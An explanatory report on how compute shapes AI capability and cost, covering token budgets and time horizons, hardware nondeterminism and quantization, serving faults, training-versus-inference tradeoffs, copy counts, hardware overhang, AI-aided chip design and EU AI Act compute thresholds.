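A run can cost more without being worse value for money. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. A model may take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Redwood Research expects cost to rise in proportion to task length at first and then much faster as the model nears its limit, with better models staying in the proportional range for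 longer tasks. If this is right, doubling the speed would let a model finish tasks about twice as long before a deadline within the proportional range, and would help less beyond it.

### Time horizons at different budgets

Many forecasts of AI progress are based on time horizons, which depend on the token budget. AISI uses the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's hacking exercises, the leading model's horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million, with the same weights.

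With 20 times as many tokens, the horizon grew only sevenfold, an average of about 57% for each doubling of the budget. If tokens were the only limit, the model could have done tasks at least 20 times as long, but a model with enough tokens can still make a mistake it never corrects.

Measured progress was also faster at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon on these exercises had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on tests with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

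The trend became steeper because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If the larger budget had multiplied every model's horizon by seven, all the points on a logarithmic chart would have moved up by the same distance and the doubling time would have stayed the same. A slope 60% steeper divides the doubling time by 1.6, which would reduce 4.7 months to about 2.9. Over a year, the horizon would then grow 17-fold instead of about sixfold. This is only an illustration, since the 4.7 months come from a longer period than the 60%.

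The 14-hour estimate is probably less certain than the 2-hour one. METR quotes AISI as saying that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. When a model solves nearly every task in a set, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit.

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this kind, usually refers to a 50% success rate on software tasks. METR, too, gives each model a fixed token budget. In the original 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues wrote that the token limits were high enough for success rates to level off. If that still holds for newer models, more tokens would change METR's results very little. If it doesn't, the method understates those models' horizons, and it would also overstate the doubling time if it understates the newest models' horizons the most.

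The evidence does not settle which is true. AISI and Irregular noted that METR's results suggested little gain from very large budgets on some software tasks. The flat curves on SWE-Bench Pro are consistent with this, but the curves on TerminalBench and the long runs on MirrorCode are not. AISI's 60% comes from hacking exercises and from one pair of budgets, so it cannot be used to correct METR's trend.

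Testing at very large budgets is expensive, so researchers would like to predict the results from shorter runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full test took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or nearly 27 billion in all. The short runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a better model would solve, so Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will still need larger budgets.

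METR describes another measure, the expenditure horizon, that uses the whole curve. Let s_A(x) be the model's score after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) a person's score after spending the same amount. The expenditure horizon is the largest x at which s_A(x) is at least as high as s_H(x). If new hardware halves the price of tokens, the model's score for x dollars becomes s_A(2x). On a task where the model leads at first and a person overtakes it later, the person would then need to spend more to catch up, so the same weights would have a longer expenditure horizon, while their time horizon at 2.5 million tokens would not change.

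## The same weights run on different chips

Moving a model to another type of chip will often change the text it produces, even with the same weights, prompt and token budget. The chips add numbers in a different order, which affects the rounding.

Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits of every number, and let a = 1.00, b = 0.004 and c = 0.004. Working from the left, a + b is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding c gives 1.00 again. If the chip adds b and c first, it gets 0.008, and a + 0.008 is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. So

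(a + b) + c = 1.00, but a + (b + c) = 1.01.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. In a real example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the BF16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 is about 1.008 if the chip adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 and 1.0 first. For these numbers, FP32, which uses 32 bits and keeps about seven digits, gives the same result in both orders.

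Each number a layer produces is typically the sum of thousands of products, and a chip splits this sum into parts that it adds in parallel. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the software splits the sums differently for each type of chip. Nvidia's fastest multiplication units, called tensor cores, also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. However, Cankaya found that separate cards of the same type gave identical results down to the last bit.

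### How one token changes the rest of the text

Rounding matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run of a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same weights and prompt, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software always picked the most likely token, so one run continued with "know" and the other with "have". From then on the two runs had different input text, so their final answers could differ.

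Cooper and colleagues measured how close the two most likely candidates for the next token usually are in probability. For about 1% of tokens, the leading candidate was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. Changing the type of chip typically moved the ratio of their probabilities by about 6%. These figures imply that roughly 0.3% of tokens would change. At that rate, a text of 300 tokens has a 59% chance of diverging somewhere and a text of 1,000 tokens has a 95% chance, so a long chain of thought will almost always diverge.

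### Twelve ways of running one model

Yuan and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights in 12 setups. The setups combined two types of GPU (Nvidia's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer rounding than BF16.

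| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of thought, which gives rounding more chances to change a token. The test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point. The length of its answers varied by over 9,000 tokens on AIME, so a token limit could cut off an answer in one setup but not in another.

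These differences in accuracy showed no clear pattern by GPU type, number of GPUs or batch size, although the A100's token probabilities fluctuated slightly more than the L40S's. The differences also shrank with averaging. When the first DeepSeek model sampled its tokens at random, the standard deviation between six setups fell from 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem to 0.4 with 64. A real advantage for one setup would have remained after averaging, but these six differed only in batch size and number of GPUs, not GPU type.

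### Later tests on more chips

Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks using the A100, the L40S and the newer H100. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each test produced different text on at least one pair of chips. Doing the arithmetic in FP32 cut this to 0.51% or less. Their method, which fixes the order of addition and avoids the tensor cores, left one differing problem across all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. But the tensor cores are the H100's main advantage, and without them most layers ran faster on the L40S than on the H100.

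When a different chip changed a model's text, the score seldom improved. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran one model with 1.7 billion weights on two Nvidia cards. The cards produced different tokens in about 58% of the calls in the main tests, but each configuration's accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between them. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared GPU types for two diffusion language models. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.24 points on question answering and between 0.1 and 2.6 points on programming.

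In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times each on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend-910, while other prompts shared the batch. Token probabilities fluctuated by almost the same amount on all four chips, and the fluctuations were noticeable only where several tokens were plausible. A user's answer can therefore depend on which other requests the chip is processing at the same time, even if the hardware stays the same.

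### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantization, which stores the weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, changes the numbers more than reordering a sum does. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Practical formats use a separate scale for each small block of weights, which reduces the rounding errors.

Quantizing a model can save a lot of memory. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) examines two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list. The larger has 27 billion weights and takes up 54 gigabytes in BF16, but less than 17 in one 4-bit format. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips can calculate directly in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so an operator who moves to them has a reason to quantize the model as well.

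Blagojevich and Sunderland compared the changes caused by quantization with the variation that occurs without it. On 2,400 questions, restarting a server, changing the serving software or changing the batch size changed at most 0.92% of the decisions. Quantizing to 8 bits changed 0.9% to 2.1%, and quantizing to 4 bits changed 3.5% to 5.8%. They also ran the larger model on 31,275 questions and sorted the decisions that changed.

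| Format | Decisions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | −0.07 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | −0.11 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | −0.02 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | −0.65 |

The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. The Q4_K_M version had almost the same accuracy as the original, but it got 436 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly. Most changes were on questions where the original had low confidence.

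Long reasoning can lose more accuracy, since an early mistake affects everything after it. *ReQAT* (2026) tested a reasoning model with 14 billion weights on AIME problems. After further training, the model scored between 63.7% and 65.5% in BF16, depending on the amount of training, but only 54.4% to 57.7% after a plain conversion to 4-bit weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the developers of a family of open models, found much smaller losses. Across seven tests, including one of hard science questions and one of recent AIME problems, the NVFP4 format lowered the average score by 0.6 points for a model with 375 billion weights and 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. The two results don't conflict, because the formats and models differ and the K2-Horizon average includes easier tests.

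A quantized model is strictly a different model, because its weights are different numbers. It is a close copy, and the difference hardly matters for many uses, but it may not pass every test the original passed. *ReQAT* also describes a way to recover the lost accuracy by training the model with the rounding in place. This raised the score to 68.0%, but the retrained model is even more clearly a different model from the original.

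A chip can also keep the stored weights unchanged but round the numbers that pass between layers, so its arithmetic affects what the model does in one pass even when the weights are identical. *K2-Horizon* compares versions of its largest model that share the same 4-bit weights. Rounding the numbers passed between layers to 4 bits as well lowered the average on three tests by 0.74 points.

Quantization can still be the better choice for an operator with limited memory. The Q4_K_M version of Cloudflare's larger model takes slightly less space than the smaller, 9-billion-weight model in BF16, and it was about 1.5 points more accurate on the 31,275 questions.

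### Faults and differences between services

Mistakes in serving a model can do more harm than rounding. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, describes faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over the preceding weeks. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

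The remaining fault came from a mismatch in precision. Google's compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip, ran some steps in 16 bits and others in 32. As a result, different steps could rank different tokens as the most likely, and the system sometimes dropped the best candidate. Anthropic had not changed the weights, and it denied ever lowering quality because of demand. It was slow to find the causes partly because the symptoms differed between types of hardware and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic's tests did not show the drop in quality.

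When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can serve the model with its own chips, software and settings. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME problems. Several hosts scored 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, scored 36.7%. A Microsoft engineer explained that older serving software had ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used medium instead. Azure's lower score therefore came from its settings, and Microsoft could correct it without new chips.

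Serving software can also affect scores when the same researchers run every test. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five serving programs and, according to Blagojevich and Sunderland, found that changing only the program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, scores differed by only one point between GPUs, so a change in score after a hardware upgrade may well come from software installed with the new chips.

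### When speed itself is the ability

Cerebras and Anthropic say that their faster services, which can cost several times as much per token, keep the quality of the standard ones. This can only mean the same average quality, because rounding will often make the text differ. A small drop in average quality is also hard to detect. If the standard service answers 80% of questions correctly, a tester would need a separate set of about 25,000 questions for each service to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point. Asking both services the same questions would cut this to a few thousand, if only about 3% of answers changed between right and wrong.

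A faster service can succeed where a slower one fails, even when their answers are identical. In spoken conversation, people usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns. Speech needs only three or four tokens a second, which most services easily exceed, but any reasoning before the first word delays the reply. At 33 tokens a second, 300 tokens of reasoning cause nine seconds of silence, and most people would assume the line had gone dead. At 14 times that speed, the silence lasts about two thirds of a second.

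A deadline has a similar effect. Suppose that diagnosing a failing machine takes 20,000 tokens and the machine will stop in five minutes. At 33 tokens a second, the diagnosis takes ten minutes and arrives too late, but at 14 times that speed it takes 43 seconds. The success rate rises from zero to the model's accuracy on the task, with the same number of tokens.

The gain is smaller when the model has to wait for something else. If an agent spends 60% of its time generating text and 40% waiting for other programs to run, then by Amdahl's law, generating text 14 times faster makes the whole job only about 2.3 times faster. A ten-minute job would still take about 4.4 minutes, including four minutes of waiting.

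## One cluster used for training, longer reasoning or more copies

While one agent waits for another program to finish, the chips can work on someone else's request. The operator of a large cluster therefore cares about the total computation it performs as well as the speed of each answer. The operator can use that computation to train a new model, let the current model reason for longer, or run more copies of it.

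The cluster in the earlier training example has 10,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, for a total of 4 × 10^18. It trained a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in a little over 17 days. Suppose the operator now replaces the chips with ones that are twice as fast.

### The scaling law and the next model

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in real text. Researchers measure the remaining error as "loss", the average of −log(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

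Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their models.

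The formula has no term for hardware speed. A finished model has a fixed N, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on, so faster chips don't change its loss. Training compute, C ≈ 6ND, is also a count of operations, regardless of which machine performs them or how long they take. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) calls this "logical compute". Hardware matters when a developer plans the next model, because the number of chips and the time available for training determine how large C can be.

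For a given C, more weights mean fewer training tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and minimising the loss gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

If the two exponents are equal, the best split makes the two avoidable parts of the loss equal, and N and D both grow in proportion to the square root of C. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways and found that N should grow as C to a power between 0.46 and 0.50.

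*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) discusses exponents of about 0.35 and the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight. With these values, avoidable loss is proportional to C^(−0.175), where C is the training compute. Doubling the compute cuts avoidable loss by 11%, and increasing it tenfold cuts the loss by a third. In 17 days, the old cluster could train a model with 224 billion weights on 4.5 trillion tokens, while the new one could train a model with 316 billion weights on 6.3 trillion.

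How a developer divides its compute can matter as much as the hardware. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and generating each token takes about a quarter as much computation as with Gopher.

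Lower loss does not translate directly into more useful work. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes how forecasters often convert loss into test accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The same fall in loss can therefore change a score a lot in the middle of the curve and hardly at all near the ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but calls it an observed pattern that may break down beyond current experience. It gives the example of GPT-4.5, which improved as the scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway.

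### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

The example model has 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, or 100 tokens per weight instead of 20. With the constants above, its avoidable loss is about 4% higher than that of the 224-billion-weight model, and a run with the best split between weights and tokens would have reached the same loss with a fifth less compute. But each token it generates takes less than half as much compute.

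That tradeoff is worthwhile for a popular service. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that 300 million people using 1,000 tokens a day each would require about 110 trillion forward passes a year. Those passes would take about ten times the compute needed to train a model the size of GPT-3 with the best split between model size and training data.

Their 2023 analysis covered several techniques that trade one kind of compute for the other. The table gives the largest trade they estimated for each, converted from powers of ten.

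| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer weights, more training tokens | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning (removing the least useful weights) | 10 times more | 10 times less |
| Tree search in Hex | 40 times less | 40 times more |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times less | 1 million times more |

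The last row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated it over twice the range of their data, and on an easier set of mathematics problems the gains from extra attempts stopped. They had too little data to quantify the effect of chain of thought, which at the time users either asked for or didn't. They expected combinations of techniques to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000 on tasks where answers can't be checked easily, because combining techniques usually gives less than the sum of their separate effects.

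The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training (the main stage of training, on huge amounts of text). The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few powers of ten. Ord cites Villalobos and Atkinson for this, so his figure is not an independent measurement.

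By Ord's figure, doubling inference compute improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 1.4 to 2. An operator that uses new chips to let its present model reason twice as long gets that benefit immediately, on tasks where longer reasoning helps. Using the chips for training instead doubles the training compute and produces a model that is better at most tasks, but only after a new training run.

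Longer reasoning also uses extra computation on every answer, but the operator can choose how much to use for each query, whereas a larger model takes more computation on all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that easy queries can get quick answers while hard or valuable ones get more computation.

Which use is better also depends on the task and on how well the operator can recognise a good answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a system generates several candidate answers and a scoring function picks one. In this model, extra candidates help more than extra training data when the scoring function is accurate and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task becomes harder.

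### Gains without retraining

A model can also improve after training with no change in hardware. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared many such improvements by converting each into an equivalent amount of training.

Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and an enhancement raises its score to p\*. Let C′ be the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p\*. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If it is 5, the enhancement improves the test score as much as using five times the training compute would.

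| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a web browser | over 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Use of a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | over 10 | none | 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

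The browser and the other tools gave large gains without extra inference compute, so they did not need faster chips. They did require some further training, which changes the weights. Chain of thought and the agent used the original weights, but chain of thought needed 10 times more inference compute and the agent needed 80 times more.

The last three rows are a rough check on Ord's figure. If each gain grew at a steady rate with inference compute, a tenfold increase would be worth about 9 times more training for chain of thought, 3.4 times for the agent and 4.1 times for the second model. All three are within his range of 3 to 10, though the gains are minimum values and each comes from only a few tests.

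Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. They point out that an enhancement usually helps with one kind of task, while more training helps with many. For example, learning to use a calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times more training would, without improving its translation.

### What reasoning models changed

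Since 2024, developers have trained models specifically to use long chains of thought. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on three tests of science and mathematics. This gain came from both the new training and the longer answers, so an operator could not get all of it by giving an older model more time.

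Such training has also weakened the link between a model's ability and its total training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes a later argument by Ord that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs. He also holds that matching the effect of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If so, developers would get much of their progress by making every answer more expensive. Epoch AI replies that these ratios are based on little data and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

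Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the scaling law to include k, the number of attempts at each problem:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

G and γ are two more fitted constants. If the operator can use C_inf FLOP per answer token across all attempts, the number of attempts is k = C_inf/(2N), so a model half the size gets twice as many. At 140 billion FLOP per token, a model with 70 billion weights gets one attempt and a model with 7 billion gets ten.

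Including the attempts shifted the best choice towards much smaller models trained on far more than 20 tokens per weight. Roberts and colleagues then trained such models and found that they did better than conventionally trained ones with the same inference budget. But all their models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were simple. The researchers also measured coverage, which is useful only when someone can pick out the right answer.

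In this formula, faster hardware also affects the choice of N. A larger C_inf shrinks the last term, so a small model offers less benefit and the best size moves back up. The best model to train for the old cluster may therefore not be the best for the new one, even with the same training compute.

### How many copies the cluster can run

To find the number of copies, divide the cluster's useful FLOP/s by the FLOP/s that one copy needs. A copy of the 100-billion-weight model writing 20 tokens a second needs 20 × 2 × 10^11 = 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The original cluster could therefore run

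4 × 10^18 ÷ 4 × 10^12 = 1 million copies.

The actual number of copies would be lower because memory bandwidth is limited. If this cut the chips' useful rate to a quarter of their rate in training, the cluster could run 250,000 copies.

Any developer able to train a large model can also run many copies of it. Training a model uses as much compute as generating three times the number of tokens it was trained on (6ND ÷ 2N = 3D). If it performed useful computation at the same rate, the cluster that trained the example model in 17 days could generate 30 trillion tokens in the next 17 days.

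The number of tasks the cluster can finish depends on T, the number of tokens each one takes. With F for the cluster's useful FLOP/s,

tasks per second = F ÷ (2N × T).

| | 100,000 tokens per task | 10 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day, original cluster | 17.3 million | 173,000 |
| Tasks per day, twice as fast | 34.6 million | 346,000 |
| Time per task at 20 tokens a second | 83 minutes | 5.8 days |

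If each task uses 100 times as much inference, a cluster can complete only one hundredth as many tasks. Ord makes the same calculation and adds that one can also think of the system as running 100 times slower. The operator can run a million copies that each take 100 times as long or, if the tasks can be divided, 10,000 groups of 100 copies, with each group sharing one task.

By Ord's exchange rate, 100 times more inference is worth between 9 and 100 times more training, if the gains have not levelled off by then. The operator can therefore use the same weights to produce millions of ordinary answers a day or far fewer, better ones. Doubling chip speed doubles the number of either.

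Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* applies this kind of calculation to GPT-5. It estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. It also estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Combining this range with usage figures, Epoch AI settled on a middle estimate of 19 trillion.

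Converting tokens into an equivalent number of workers is harder. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. At that rate, GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate applies only to tasks the model can do.

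### Work that copies can share

Such estimates often give both a number of copies and a speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Their total output would equal that of 50 million copies at human speed, though the two arrangements would finish many projects at different times.

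A hypothetical project has 100 stages, each of which needs the results of the stage before. Each stage consists of 1,000 separate tasks, and one copy takes an hour to do each task. A thousand copies finish the project in 100 hours. A million copies also take 100 hours, because 999,000 of them have nothing to do. A thousand copies that work twice as fast finish in 50 hours.

Copies of an AI system would hardly need to wait for one another when translating a million documents or testing a million chemical formulas on a computer. An operator can speed up such work by buying more chips of the same kind, while the project with 100 stages needs chips that produce each token sooner.

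Copies that do AI research also need compute for their experiments. In the AI 2027 forecast, 35% of the company's compute goes to experiments, about six times the share used to run the AI researchers. If the company doubled the number of researchers without adding compute for experiments, it might get more ideas but would not test them any sooner.

### Hardware overhang

If a more capable system appeared tomorrow, its developer could run it on chips that already exist. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. The first such system would then quickly become many systems, perhaps very fast ones.

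Other writers use the term differently. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, reports that the author's friends gave several definitions, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author suggests that the best standard meaning would be how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs, but would prefer that people avoid the term or define it whenever they use it. The difference in meaning matters because spare chips used for training could produce a model with new weights, while spare chips used for inference let existing weights run faster or in more copies.

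Some people concerned about AI risk used the inference version to argue that developers should advance as fast as possible. They reasoned that the best systems would then always need most of the world's chips, so no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of very fast copies. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on AI risk, rejects this argument on the grounds that racing would be suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe.

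The chips used to train a model become available when training ends, and by the calculation above they can then run a great many copies of it. A common objection to the overhang argument is that developers would already be using cheap hardware if it helped, since a company would not usually build a system with human-level ability on a few chips while leaving thousands idle. This is a good objection to the idea of a large unused reserve, but it does not apply to chips that were busy with training.

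Ord counters that if the first human-level system needs heavy inference on each task, its developer can run far fewer copies, and each may cost more than the person it could replace. Policymakers and safety researchers could then study the system before it had large effects on the economy.

According to Epoch AI's figures, an hour-long software task cost about $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. A hundredfold increase in inference would raise the system's cost to between $100 and $1,000, so companies would have little reason to use it for ordinary work. Chips that cut the price per token by a factor of ten would lower that cost to between $10 and $100, and the same weights could compete with engineers.

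The evidence so far does not suggest that AI work is becoming more expensive relative to human work as models improve. Redwood Research compared the two costs on METR's tasks. At each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, the ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen from one leading model to the next. When Redwood Research limited spending on each task to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

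This weakens Ord's counterpoint for software tasks, since a human-level system that continued the trend would be cheap from the start. The first such system could still be expensive. A company could use 100 times more inference to reach some level of ability a few months before its next model reached it cheaply. It would then run a few expensive, more capable copies and many cheap, less capable ones on the same cluster.

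### Chips that AI models help to design

A finished model can also help engineers design the chips that later run it. OpenAI reported that its models had improved an already heavily optimised design for AMD's leading GPU by up to 14%. It described this as about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

The 14% refers to power, performance and area together, a combined measure that chip designers call PPA. A design can score better on PPA by using less electricity or taking up less space, without being any faster, so the 14% doesn't measure how many more tokens a second the chip would produce.

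OpenAI reports that changes proposed by the models reduced the circuit area of two arithmetic units in Jalapeño, its own chip for running models, by about 13% and 10%. One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller but took as long as before.

If each unit takes up 13% less space, about 15% more units fit in the same area. This raises the chip's maximum arithmetic rate if the designers use the space for more units and can supply the extra power. It does little to speed up a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory.

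OpenAI measured speed in a separate test, in which its models redesigned two small open-source processors. The score combined instructions per clock cycle with estimated clock frequency, and designs that gave wrong results scored zero. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors, at about 112,000 tokens per run. These were simulations of simple processors, and the designs could use up to 16 times the original area, an increase no manufacturer of large AI chips could accept.

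Improvements of this size are small compared with the tenfold steps on a capability curve. If a new chip generated tokens 14% faster, which OpenAI does not claim, the success rate would rise by about 0.7 points on the illustrative slope of 12 points per tenfold increase. Making the chip ten times as fast would take 18 such improvements in a row. At one every five months, that is seven and a half years, not counting the time needed to manufacture each chip and install it in a cluster.

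## Laws that set limits by training compute

The original example cluster performed 6 × 10^24 FLOP in its 17-day training run. With chips twice as fast, a run of the same length would perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the resulting model would face the stricter rules that the European Union applies above 10^25. The upgrade would not change the legal status of the model the cluster had already trained. The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models or developers to regulate, and running a finished model for longer does not increase its training compute.

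### The EU's line at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets basic duties for every "general-purpose" model, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the usual threshold for such models at 10^23 FLOP of training compute, if they generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

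Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore do widespread harm, for example to public health or security. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure.

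The provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of passing the line or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The guidelines give this formula as one way to do it:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak FLOP/s and U is the share of that peak actually used. For the same training run, chips twice as fast double H and halve L, so C stays the same. Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%.

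Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for some other AI systems but left these duties in place. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Exceptions above the line and additions below it

Under Article 52, a provider can argue in its notification that its model passed 10^25 FLOP but does not present systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as test results or forecasts based on scaling laws. It cannot use safeguards as an argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

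If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A provider that relied on low scores from short test runs might have to do this after giving the model a much larger token budget.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria, which include the number of weights and the amount of data and computation used in training, as well as the model's results on capability tests, the tools it can access and its number of users. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

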